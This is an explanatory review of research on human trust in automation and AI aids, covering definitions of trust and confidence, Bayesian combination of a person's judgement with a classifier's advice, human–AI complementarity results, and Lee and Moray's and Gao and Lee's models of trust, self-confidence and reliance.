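# Human Confidence and Trust in Automation: Can the Models Be Combined into an Account of Assisted Judgement?

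## What do belief, confidence, trust and reliance mean when someone uses an aid?

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to follow a machine's advice or leave a task to it. Much of the early work concerned pilots, ships' crews and the operators of industrial plants, and the field now also covers classifiers and chatbots. An aid is any automated system that advises a person or can do the task for them. Since the early 1990s, engineers, psychologists, computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models of what goes on in the person who uses an aid, but they have not always meant the same things by the same words. "Trust" can mean a probability, a feeling or the act of handing over control, depending on the writer.

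Suppose a moderator at an online shop sorts product reviews into genuine and fake, and half of the reviews are fake. Working alone, the moderator is right 70% of the time. A classifier that is right 80% of the time then shows its verdict on each review, and the moderator makes the final decision.

A belief is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The moderator holds several at once, for instance that this review is fake (say 65%) and that the classifier is right about some share of reviews. Beliefs can be wrong. A moderator who remembers a few of the classifier's silly mistakes may put its accuracy at 60% when it is actually 80%. Self-confidence is the moderator's belief about their own ability. It can concern the whole task ("I get about 70% of these right") or one answer ("I'm 95% sure about this one"), and the two often differ.

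The classifier may also show a number beside its verdict, such as "fake, 90%". This is its stated confidence, the probability of being right that an aid reports with its answer. How the moderator should interpret the number depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated classifier marks at 80%, 80% are right. People's self-confidence can be checked for calibration in the same way. Even a well-calibrated number may not be useful, though. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and shows 80% beside every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help the moderator decide which verdicts to doubt.

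Many models use log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, which they don't do as probabilities.

Finally, reliance is the observable act of following an aid's advice or leaving the task to it. In the example, reliance is clearest when the moderator first thinks "genuine", sees the classifier's label of "fake" and switches. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the moderator relied on the classifier.

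### Trust: an attitude, a willingness or a belief?

Most researchers on automation start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions must hold, so trust would not be involved if the moderator already knew which reviews were fake, or if nothing depended on getting them right.

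Lee and See place this definition in a chain taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The moderator has seen the classifier get most reviews right and believes that it usually does. This belief leads the moderator to feel that the classifier is helpful, and that attitude is trust. The moderator then intends to go along with the classifier in doubtful cases. The term reliance covers only the behaviour that follows, when the moderator goes along with it on the next doubtful review.

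Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because each step in the chain also depends on other factors. According to Lee and See, workload, the effort of engaging the aid, perceived risk and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to an intention to use the aid. Lack of time and mistakes in setting up the system can then prevent the operator from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

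Reliance also affects trust. People learn what an aid can do largely by relying on it, so those who don't trust an aid have little chance to come to trust it. This is less of a problem with some aids than others. The moderator can check the classifier's verdicts without acting on them, whereas an operator can see what an automatic pump controller does only while it runs the pump. Lee and See think this feedback may explain why operators differ so much from one another: a slightly more trusting person engages the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier one stays with manual control and never sees it work.

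In Lee and See's account, trust is more than a belief because it involves feeling. They sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People can reason about that information, or go by categories and reputation, but they also react to it emotionally, and emotion influences their reasoning more than the reverse. Performance is the easiest of these kinds of information to put into an equation, because one can count it.

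Other definitions put trust at a different point in the chain. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as one side's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions" of the other, which makes it something close to an intention. This was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. They objected to treating trust as an intention because workload and self-confidence also change what people intend, so their effects become hard to separate from the effect of trust.

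Still others define trust as a belief. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi defined it as a mental state, a belief about achieving a goal through another agent. They see trust as a structure of beliefs and goals that no single probability can replace. Lee and See quote an older definition, from research on close relationships, that ties trust directly to the subjective probability of future events. This definition suits modellers best because they can compare a probability with the aid's actual record.

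The choice has practical consequences. Suppose the shop announces that anyone who deletes a genuine review will lose a day's pay. The moderator still believes that the classifier is right 80% of the time, but is probably less willing to delete a review on its word. A researcher who measures trust by asking about willingness would record a fall in trust, and one who asks for a probability would record no change. (Mayer and colleagues handle this by treating perceived risk as a separate quantity, which a person weighs against trust before acting.)

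There is also evidence that people's reported trust in an aid does not reliably predict how much they rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites much research in which people report that they trust an AI system and then don't use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

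Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires the other party to have good will or to respond to commitments. Everett and colleagues reply that whether an AI system can take part in such a relationship is a separate question from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply seems sufficient for predicting what people do with an aid, but it leaves open whether people are making a mistake when they talk this way.

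### Confidence is not the same as trust

In everyday English, "I have confidence in it" and "I trust it" mean nearly the same thing. Bonnie Muir, who ran some of the early experiments on trust in automation, argued in 1994 that researchers should distinguish between them. A person may attach a level of certainty to a prediction they make, and Muir described confidence as "a qualifier which is associated with a particular prediction" (quoted in Adams, 2005, *Trust vs. Confidence*). Trust is the wider expectation about the aid itself, which for Muir included its competence and its responsibility towards the user.

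The moderator may have noticed that the classifier always misjudges sarcasm, and so be almost certain that it will misjudge the sarcastic review now on the screen. The moderator then has high confidence in that prediction but low trust in the classifier for this review.

Adams adds two differences that Muir did not spell out. First, a confidence judgement concerns one specific event and can rest largely on past frequencies, while a trust judgement also depends on what sort of agent is involved. Second, trust requires something to be at stake, while confidence does not. Whether a colleague will arrive at a meeting on time is a question of confidence for a bystander who knows the colleague's record, but a question of trust for a friend whose evening depends on it.

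Adams concludes from this that even an algebraic combination of many confidence judgements would not amount to a trust judgement, because trust involves going beyond the evidence. This should concern anyone hoping for a mathematical account. The argument is conceptual and draws mostly on ideas about trust between people, but it can be tested for an aid by adding a term for trust to a model that predicts reliance from beliefs about accuracy and the stakes. Adams has a point if the added term improves the predictions; otherwise it makes no practical difference.

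Such a test is hard because nobody observes trust directly. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe trust as an internal state and reliance as a behavioural proxy for it. They note that the two usually rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. Modellers call a quantity like trust a latent state, meaning that it appears in the equations but they have to infer it from behaviour or ratings.

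### Where trust comes from

Two moderators using the same classifier may trust it to very different degrees. In a later review with the same main title, *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 101 papers containing 127 experiments and sorted the factors that make trust vary into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before using any particular system. Age, culture and personality all affect it. There is little good evidence that the most trusting people are the most careless. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

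Situational trust depends on immediate circumstances, such as the weather, the difficulty of the task, or the user's workload and mood. A driver may be happy to let an automated car drive on an empty road but not to let it overtake. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on driving, lists self-confidence among the influences on situational trust. Lee and See treat self-confidence as a separate factor that combines with trust to produce an intention, and they cite an analysis of plant operators' ratings in which the two were independent. Models that weigh trust against self-confidence work only if the two are separable.

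Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into initial learned trust, which exists before the first use, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. The moderator who has read the classifier's documentation has some initial learned trust. After a morning's work, dynamic learned trust probably matters more. It depends on more than the number of errors, since people lose more trust when automation fails on an easy task than on a hard one, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note.

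The layers of trust also change at different speeds. Dispositional trust hardly changes during an experiment, learned trust shifts as the aid's record grows, and situational trust can change from one minute to the next. A model that tracks only the aid's successes and failures will therefore miss part of what changes trust.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting an aid when it is right. In Lee and See's example, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. The older literature calls these two failures misuse and disuse.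 Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

It helps to count the opportunities for each. If the moderator and the classifier make their mistakes independently, 100 reviews divide up as follows.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderator right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Moderator wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

The moderator and the aid disagree on 38 reviews. On 14 of these the moderator is right and would over-rely by switching to the aid's answer. On the other 24 the aid is right and the moderator would under-rely by not switching. A moderator who never switches gets 70 reviews right, and one who always switches gets 80. With perfectly appropriate reliance, the moderator would get 94 right and miss only the 6 on which both are wrong.

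The count also shows that the definitions can class a person's best available strategy as over-reliance. A moderator who cannot tell the classifier's good verdicts from its bad ones does best by always following it, but by these definitions will over-rely on it 14 times in every 100 reviews. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. A single bad outcome therefore shows little about whether the person judged badly, because that depends on what they could have known at the time.

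Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance are particular acts. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and ignore contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is correct. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would have accepted the same advice from a human.

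Lee and See trace misuse and disuse in part to trust that does not fit the aid. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add that trust should have good resolution, so that it changes noticeably when the automation's capability changes, and that it should attach to the right part of a system. A moderator who trusted the classifier equally on long and one-line reviews, when it was good only at the long ones, would meet neither of these last two conditions. This use of "calibrated" is looser than the probabilistic one, because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 can't be compared with an accuracy of 80% until somebody specifies how the two scales correspond.

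### What an account of assisted judgement has to do

A useful account would have to predict reliance, including which of the 38 disagreements the moderator will switch on and how that would change if the classifier improved or began to show its stated confidence. It would also have to explain the moderator's choices, because the same behaviour can have different causes. One moderator ignores the classifier because they think it is right only 60% of the time. Another knows it is right 80% of the time but ignores it because they overestimate their own accuracy at 90%. They may make the same choices, but the first moderator needs to see the classifier's record, while the second needs to see their own.

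The account should also help people decide better, which in this example means moving the score from 80 towards 94. Good prediction doesn't guarantee that, because a model could predict every click the moderator makes without raising the score. A change to the screen might raise it even if nobody knew what the moderator believed.

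## How should a rational person combine their own judgement with an aid's advice?

Helping people use advice better requires knowing how they should use it. For a yes/no question, and under a few assumptions, probability theory gives an exact rule for combining one's own judgement with the advice. Researchers compare what people actually do with this rule.

Suppose the moderator reads a review and thinks there is a 70% chance it is genuine. The classifier then marks it "fake, 80%". Half of all reviews are fake, as before. Suppose also that the moderator and the classifier are well calibrated and make their mistakes independently.

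Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds one held before seeing some evidence by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the review were genuine than if it were fake. The odds start at 1 to 1, so the moderator's 7 to 3 must come entirely from reading the review, which therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. By the same reasoning, the classifier's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Because the mistakes are independent, the two ratios multiply to 7/12, which is a probability of 7/19, or 0.37. In log-odds the multiplication becomes a sum:

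0.847 − 1.386 = −0.539

The total is negative, so the review is more likely fake than genuine, and the moderator should switch to "fake". The moderator's initial opinion still raises the probability that the review is genuine above the 20% implied by the classifier's verdict alone.

Each opinion already includes the starting odds, so if those odds are not even, adding the two opinions' log-odds counts them twice. Subtracting the starting log-odds once corrects this. The correction can matter a great deal. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease so rare that neither a doctor nor an aid alone could be sure enough to justify treatment. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has the disease, and the doctor and the aid each have evidence that is 20 times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one. Either piece of evidence alone raises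 the probability of disease to only 17%, but together they raise it to 80%.

### Different errors, same choice

Suppose two moderators both keep the review. One multiplies their own evidence by 1.8, which gives 1.525 − 1.386 = 0.139, or a 53% chance that the review is genuine. The other halves the classifier's evidence, which gives 0.847 − 0.693 = 0.154, or 54%.

The choice depends only on the ratio between the two weights. A moderator who doubled their own evidence would make the same choice on every review as one who halved the classifier's, but their confidence would differ. If the classifier had instead marked the review "genuine, 80%", the correct combined probability would be 90%. The moderator who counts their own evidence 1.8 times would report 95%, and the one who halves the classifier's would report 82%. So to find out which error someone is making, a researcher should ask for their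 final confidence as well as their final answer.

### When the assumptions fail

Halving the aid's evidence can be reasonable. Suppose the classifier is overconfident, and only 65% of the verdicts it marks at 80% are right. The verdict is then worth 0.619 in log-odds instead of 1.386, the probability that the review is genuine comes to 56%, and the moderator should keep it. The moderator should weigh a verdict by how often such verdicts have been right, whatever number the classifier shows. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people can learn to make this correction from experience. The moderator's own confidence may need correcting too. Someone who says 70% but is right 82% of the time on such reviews should give their own evidence about 1.8 times as much weight.

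Independence is a harder condition to meet, because people and aids often rely on the same cues. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat each opinion as a sum of many small cues and define overlap as the share of the aid's cues that the person already has. If the person and the aid are equally accurate, each opinion should get a weight of 1/(1 + overlap). With no overlap, each weight is 1 and the result is the plain sum. With complete overlap, the second opinion adds nothing, so each weight is one half and two opinions of 80% combine to 80%. With an overlap of one half, they combine to 86%, whereas a plain sum would give 94%.

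The stronger the aid, the faster the person's weight falls as the two share more cues. Suppose the classifier shares a quarter of its cues with the moderator. Because the classifier has many more cues, this quarter amounts to nearly two thirds of the moderator's. Kong and colleagues' formula then gives weights of 0.42 for the moderator and 0.89 for the classifier. The review in the example has a 29% chance of being genuine, and the correlation in this case strengthens the case for switching.

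Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues prove that this can make a person less accurate with an aid than without one, if the aid is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows. The harm is modest, however. Under their formula, the accuracy of a person who is right 70% of the time alone, and who otherwise gives the aid full weight, falls to about 69% at worst. The overlap may also be small in practice. Kong and colleagues estimated it from data on crowdworkers who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. It was 0.07 for one model and 0.13 for another, and about 0.20 on mathematics questions.

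How bad each error would be should affect the moderator's choice but not their belief about the review. If deleting a genuine review is twice as bad as leaving a fake one up, the moderator should delete only when the chance that the review is fake exceeds two thirds. In the example that chance is 63%, so the moderator should leave the review up even though it is probably fake. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the moderator had ignored the classifier, when its verdict had raised the moderator's estimate of the chance that the review was fake from 30% to 63%.

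### Where does trust enter?

In this benchmark, trust is only the weight on a source's evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person multiplies the aid's log-odds by a trust term, counting the aid's evidence in full when the term is 1 and discounting it when the term is below 1.

They describe the trust term as a habit of discounting rather than a belief that the aid is weak, because a low opinion of an aid's overall accuracy is no reason to discount its stated confidence. A weak but well-calibrated aid reports numbers near 50% most of the time, but when it reports 80%, that is as reliable as 80% from a strong aid. Suspecting that the aid overstates its confidence, however, does justify a trust term below 1. The discount can therefore be rational, but a person's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is.

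Full trust is not always best either, as someone who neglects overlap does better to discount a weak and redundant aid. If the aid has half as much evidence as the person and shares nine tenths of it with them, their ideal trust term is about 0.18. When the moderator and the classifier share a quarter of the classifier's cues, it is about 2.1. In both cases, the error in trust partly offsets the error of neglecting overlap.

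*Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) gives a general mathematical form to the idea that trust is a weight. It distinguishes how much a person trusts a statement they receive from how probable they think it is. Suppose the moderator is already 95% sure that a review is fake, and a stranger with no credibility says so. The moderator thinks the statement is very probably true but puts no trust in it as evidence, and so remains 95% sure.

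In Richardson's theory, a learner is a function that takes a state of belief, a statement and a degree of trust, and returns a new state of belief. The axioms require that the learner's beliefs stay the same if it has no trust in the statement, and that it accepts the statement completely if it has full trust, so that hearing it again changes nothing. They also require that hearing the same statement from two independent sources has the same effect as hearing it once with a combined degree of trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, degrees s and t combine to s + t − st.

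In the simplest example, a learner moves a fraction of the way from their present belief to certainty, and that fraction is their trust in the report. A moderator who thinks an item is 30% likely to be fake, and receives a report of "fake" with trust 0.5, moves to 65%. A second independent report with the same trust raises the belief to 82.5%, the same result as one report with trust 0.75.

Bayesian updating belongs to another family of learners, which multiply the log of the likelihood ratio by the degree of trust before adding it to the log of the prior odds. Bayes' rule uses a multiplier of 1, and for a yes/no question the multiplier is the same as Kong and colleagues' trust term. A multiplier of 1 is less than full trust in the classifier's number, because someone who trusted the number fully would adopt it in place of their own opinion, which would leave "genuine" at 20% instead of 37%.

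Richardson's examples also show that the right weight to give a source can depend on the person as well as the source. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy readings, moves the old estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new reading. The best value of K, called the Kalman gain, is V/(V + R), where V is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. For the same sensor, K should therefore be larger when the person is less certain of their current estimate. This means a person may rely heavily on an aid because they doubt their own judgement, without thinking the aid is especially good.

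Richardson leaves open how people should choose the weight in general. *Trust as Predictive Precision* (2026) proposes an answer for sources that send noisy messages. It defines trust as the "calibrated precision" a person gives to a source's messages, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. The person learns this precision by minimising log loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability they gave to what happened. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best precision is one divided by the average squared error.

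Under this definition, messages may mislead for two reasons. The source may be noisy, or it may represent the world differently, as when the classifier counts every paid review as fake and the moderator doesn't. The definition also implies that agreement with a source isn't enough reason to trust it, since its messages must predict something. Taken literally, however, it makes trust the correct weight, so nobody could trust too much or too little, and the weight a person actually uses would need another name. It is also unclear whether precision matches what people mean when they rate their trust. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), which took a similar approach to human–robot collaboration, suggested testing this by correlating different kinds of precision with established measures of trust.

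### What a weight leaves out

Many philosophers would say that none of this is trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means relying on their competence and willingness to do something, and being vulnerable to betrayal as well as disappointment. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by motive, since we trust people to act out of goodwill but merely rely on those we expect to act out of fear or habit. Katherine Hawley also separates trust from reliance but denies that motives make the difference, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Some theories treat trust as just a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. These theories fit the benchmark best, but critics complain that they cannot distinguish trust from reliance.

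In the mathematics, vulnerability belongs with what a person could lose from an error, not with the weight they give the aid's advice. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls a willingness to be vulnerable the most common definition of trust in AI. That definition mixes the possible loss with the weight, as in the earlier case of the moderator who could lose a day's pay.

Motive is harder to account for. Suppose two classifiers have identical records, but one was built by a company that sells products on the site. The records justify giving both the same weight today, but the moderator has reason to expect the seller's classifier to go wrong on reviews of the seller's own products, especially if the records include few of them. To that extent, motive is evidence about future errors, and a modeller can include it as a belief. No weight can express the sense of having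 been wronged when such a classifier misleads. A model of assisted judgement needs to include that feeling only if it changes what people do next, for instance if they abandon an aid after a betrayal but keep using it after an equally harmful malfunction.

### Can the pair beat both of its members?

Complementarity, or synergy, means that a person and an aid perform better together than either does alone. Even a perfectly rational moderator may not achieve it. If the moderator is 70% sure of every answer and the classifier always shows 80% confidence, the moderator can at best match the classifier's 80 correct answers in 100.

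Now suppose the moderator is 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, on half the reviews but can only guess on the other half, which still gives 70% accuracy overall. Under the benchmark, the pair follows the moderator on the first half and the classifier on the second, and gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. That is five more than the classifier alone, because the moderator knows which answers to doubt. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make the general point that a fixed rule based only on the two overall accuracies usually can't produce synergy. To beat the aid, the person must overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. In this example, the moderator overrules the classifier 13 times and is right 9 times.

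Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give two possible reasons why a person with an aid may do no better than the better of the two alone. The person may have used the advice badly, or there may have been nothing to gain because one of the two was much more accurate and their errors were too closely correlated. Steyvers and Kumar suggest comparing the person's decisions with a statistical combination of the two opinions. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) tested one such combination, of people's image labels and a classifier's calibrated probabilities, and it had fewer errors on average than either source alone. That method assumes the two sources are independent, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out.

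People who do the combining themselves have had less success. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the aid alone and the two together, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

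The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. Where people were more accurate than the aid, the pairs did better than either the person or the aid alone (g = 0.46), and where the aid was more accurate, the pairs did worse than the aid alone (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the aid 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the aid 73% and the pair 90%.

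Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. But simply underweighting advice could produce much the same pattern, because a person who sticks too closely to their own opinion loses little when they are the better judge but a lot when the aid is. This explanation has some support from Kong and colleagues, who estimated that the crowdworkers gave the chatbots' evidence only about a quarter of the weight they rationally should have. The experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same studies, found that most of them neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers had been right. Synergy was higher in the studies that did tell them, though this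 finding is tentative.

Most of the aids in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. The same team has since covered generative AI in a review that AI agents carry out and keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 run drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with an aid did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it is based on the 171 results for which the researchers had also tested the aid alone. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

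Some pairs can gain even when pairs lose on average, and results can conflict even for a single model. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 88% of the time alone and 85% when a person made the final choice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed the model alone. People in that study also improved on questions that the aid could not solve alone, so copying its answers can't explain that improvement. The log-odds sum treats both opinions as fixed, but a conversation with a chatbot can give a person evidence that neither side had at the start.

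## Do people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves?

A moderator who sees a classifier's verdict can combine it with their own opinion. The operator of an industrial plant often can't do this, because at any moment either the automatic controller or the operator sets the speed of a pump. The best rule is then to leave the pump to whichever runs it better. Operators can't be sure which that is, so they have to rely on their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own skill. According to the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", they use the controller if their trust in it is greater than their self-confidence, and run the pump themselves if it is less. Self-confidence here means confidence in doing the whole task, rather than in a single decision. The hypothesis comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran at the University of Illinois in the early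 1990s, and many later models that include self-confidence build on it.

### The juice plant

Lee and Moray's participants operated a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. They could run it by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers, and a fault occurred in some trials. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, each participant in the 1992 experiment completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Lee and Moray measured the plant's performance as its output divided by its input.

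An ordinary regression showed that trust depended on performance and on whether there was a fault. But it treated each trial as if the operator had forgotten the ones before, so Lee and Moray added a memory. With its terms grouped, their equation for trust after trial t is

trust(t) = φ₁ × trust(t−1) + A₁ × [performance(t) + φ₂ × performance(t−1)] + A₂ × [fault(t) + φ₃ × fault(t−1)] + noise(t)

The first term is the part of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ weights performance and A₂ weights faults, so A₂ is negative if faults reduce trust. φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still affect trust, apart from their effect on the trust that carried over. The noise term covers everything else that affects trust.

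Suppose that half of trust carries over from one trial to the next (φ₁ = 0.5), a fault lowers trust by 2 points in each trial where it occurs, and nothing else changes. After a fault that lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 1 point, then half a point. If the fault persists, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 4 points below. Lee (1992) reports this kind of delay in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis that Moray supervised, where both brief and lasting faults affected trust over several trials.

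The next experiment added ratings of self-confidence and asked what determined how much operators used the automatic controllers. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the resulting equation from Lee and Moray's 1994 paper:

automatic(t) = φ₁ × automatic(t−1) + A₁ × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × bias + noise(t)

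The left side of the equation is the percentage of automatic control in trial t. The first term on the right represents habit, since operators tend to repeat what they did in the previous trial. The second is the difference between the two ratings, and the third is each operator's leaning towards manual control.

According to Lee, the equation explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the operators' biases, as estimated with the equation, matched their general attitudes towards automation. However, these percentages are for the whole equation, including habit and bias, which could predict the choices of an operator who leaves everything on automatic all day, even without any ratings.

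The bias term also allows each operator to have their own switching point. This matters because an operator may rate machines cautiously and themselves generously, so a 7 for trust and a 7 for self-confidence need not be equivalent. The equation therefore claims only that people use automation more as their trust rises relative to their self-confidence. Later writers usually take the hypothesis to mean that people use automation whenever trust is the larger number, which is a stricter claim and easier to refute.

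### How a fault becomes a switch to manual control

Using the 1994 equation requires repeatedly asking operators to rate their trust and self-confidence. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) wanted a model that would predict trust, self-confidence and reliance from the faults alone.

Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It describes how one person deliberates over one decision. In Gao and Lee's example, a fault may strike either the automation or the manual controls. If the automation is faulty, choosing automatic control loses 500 points and choosing manual control gains 200. If the manual controls are faulty, choosing automatic control gains 500 points and choosing manual control loses 200. When the operator gives 40% of their attention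 to a possible automation fault, automatic control seems worth 100 points and manual control −40, a difference of 140 in favour of the automation. If that share of attention rises to 60%, the difference becomes −140. Attention shifts from moment to moment, and the differences add up to a preference. The operator decides when that preference crosses a threshold.

A plant operator makes many such decisions, and each one affects what they see next. Gao and Lee's extension therefore treats these decisions as a loop. It also follows the chain from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and behaviour that Lee and See adopted.

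The operator has a belief about the capability of the automation and another about their own capability at manual control. In this model, a belief is an estimate of how well something works, not a probability. When the operator can observe the capability C, the belief B moves towards it:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

When the operator can't observe it, the belief moves back towards its starting value:

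B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

The number b₁ describes how quickly the display lets the operator learn the automation's true capability. If b₁ is 1, the operator learns it at once, and if b₁ is 10, the operator's belief moves a tenth of the remaining way towards it at each step. The number b₀ describes how firmly people hold on to their first impression. If b₀ is 1, they return to that impression as soon as they stop observing, and if b₀ is very large, they keep their latest belief.

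Trust T and self-confidence SC then follow the two beliefs with a delay:

T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B_automation(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1−s) × SC(n−1) + s × B_manual(n) + noise

A small s means that both change slowly. The preference for automation is the difference between them:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches to the automation when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, operators stay in their current mode. In the original theory, preference would settle at the difference in value divided by s. Gao and Lee multiplied the new information by s so that preference settles at the actual difference in capability, if the operator has enough time to learn it.

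John Lee, one of this model's two developers, had defined trust as an attitude two years earlier. Yet in these equations trust is only a delayed and noisy copy of the operator's belief about the automation's capability. The model does not separately represent the operator's view of the designers' purpose, or any feeling that does not come from performance.

### A run without noise

Suppose s is 0.5 and the threshold θ is 0.27, as in Gao and Lee's simulations. The display is perfect, the operator can always observe both kinds of control, and there is no noise. The automation starts out 0.3 better than manual control, P is 0.3, and the operator is using the automation.

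A fault then makes the automation 0.5 worse than manual control. The new P is half the old preference plus half the new difference, or 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. The operator now trusts the automation less than themselves but leaves it on, because −0.10 has not reached the threshold. At the next step P falls to −0.30, and the operator switches to manual control.

Suppose engineers repair the automation, but only well enough to make it 0.1 better than manual control. P rises to −0.10, then 0, 0.05 and 0.075, and approaches 0.1. It never reaches 0.27, so the operator never switches back, even though they now trust the automation more than themselves. If the repair had restored the full advantage of 0.3, the operator would have switched back at the fifth step.

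So even this model, which its builders based on the difference between trust and self-confidence, contradicts the strict hypothesis. Which kind of control an operator uses when the difference is small depends on what they were using before. Noise weakens the effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence, a preference that averages 0.1 is above the threshold about 15% of the time, so the operator would eventually switch back by chance. (Gao and Lee print 0.1 as the variance, but their threshold of 0.27 follows from their formula only if it is the standard deviation.)

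### When the aid is invisible while switched off

The run simulated an operator who could watch the automation without using it, as air traffic controllers can with a radar. Gao and Lee contrast this with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it.

When an operator switches off an aid like the sorter, their belief about it stops tracking its actual performance. Suppose the repair restores the whole advantage of 0.3, and b₀ is 50, as in Gao and Lee's simulations. The operator last observed the automation performing 0.5 worse than manual control. From then on, their belief moves only 2% of the way back towards its starting value at each step. They return to the automation after about 160 steps instead of five, because the memory of the fault has faded, not because they noticed the repair. If they had started with a low opinion of the automation, they would not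 return at all.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people return to automation after it recovers. In Lee and Moray's plant, trust did not fully recover when an automatic pump became more reliable. In two other experiments, participants used automation again as soon as it worked. Gao and Lee's simulations reproduce both patterns by changing only whether the operator can see the aid while it is off. Gao and Lee think this difference may explain the conflicting results, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

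### How well does the model fit?

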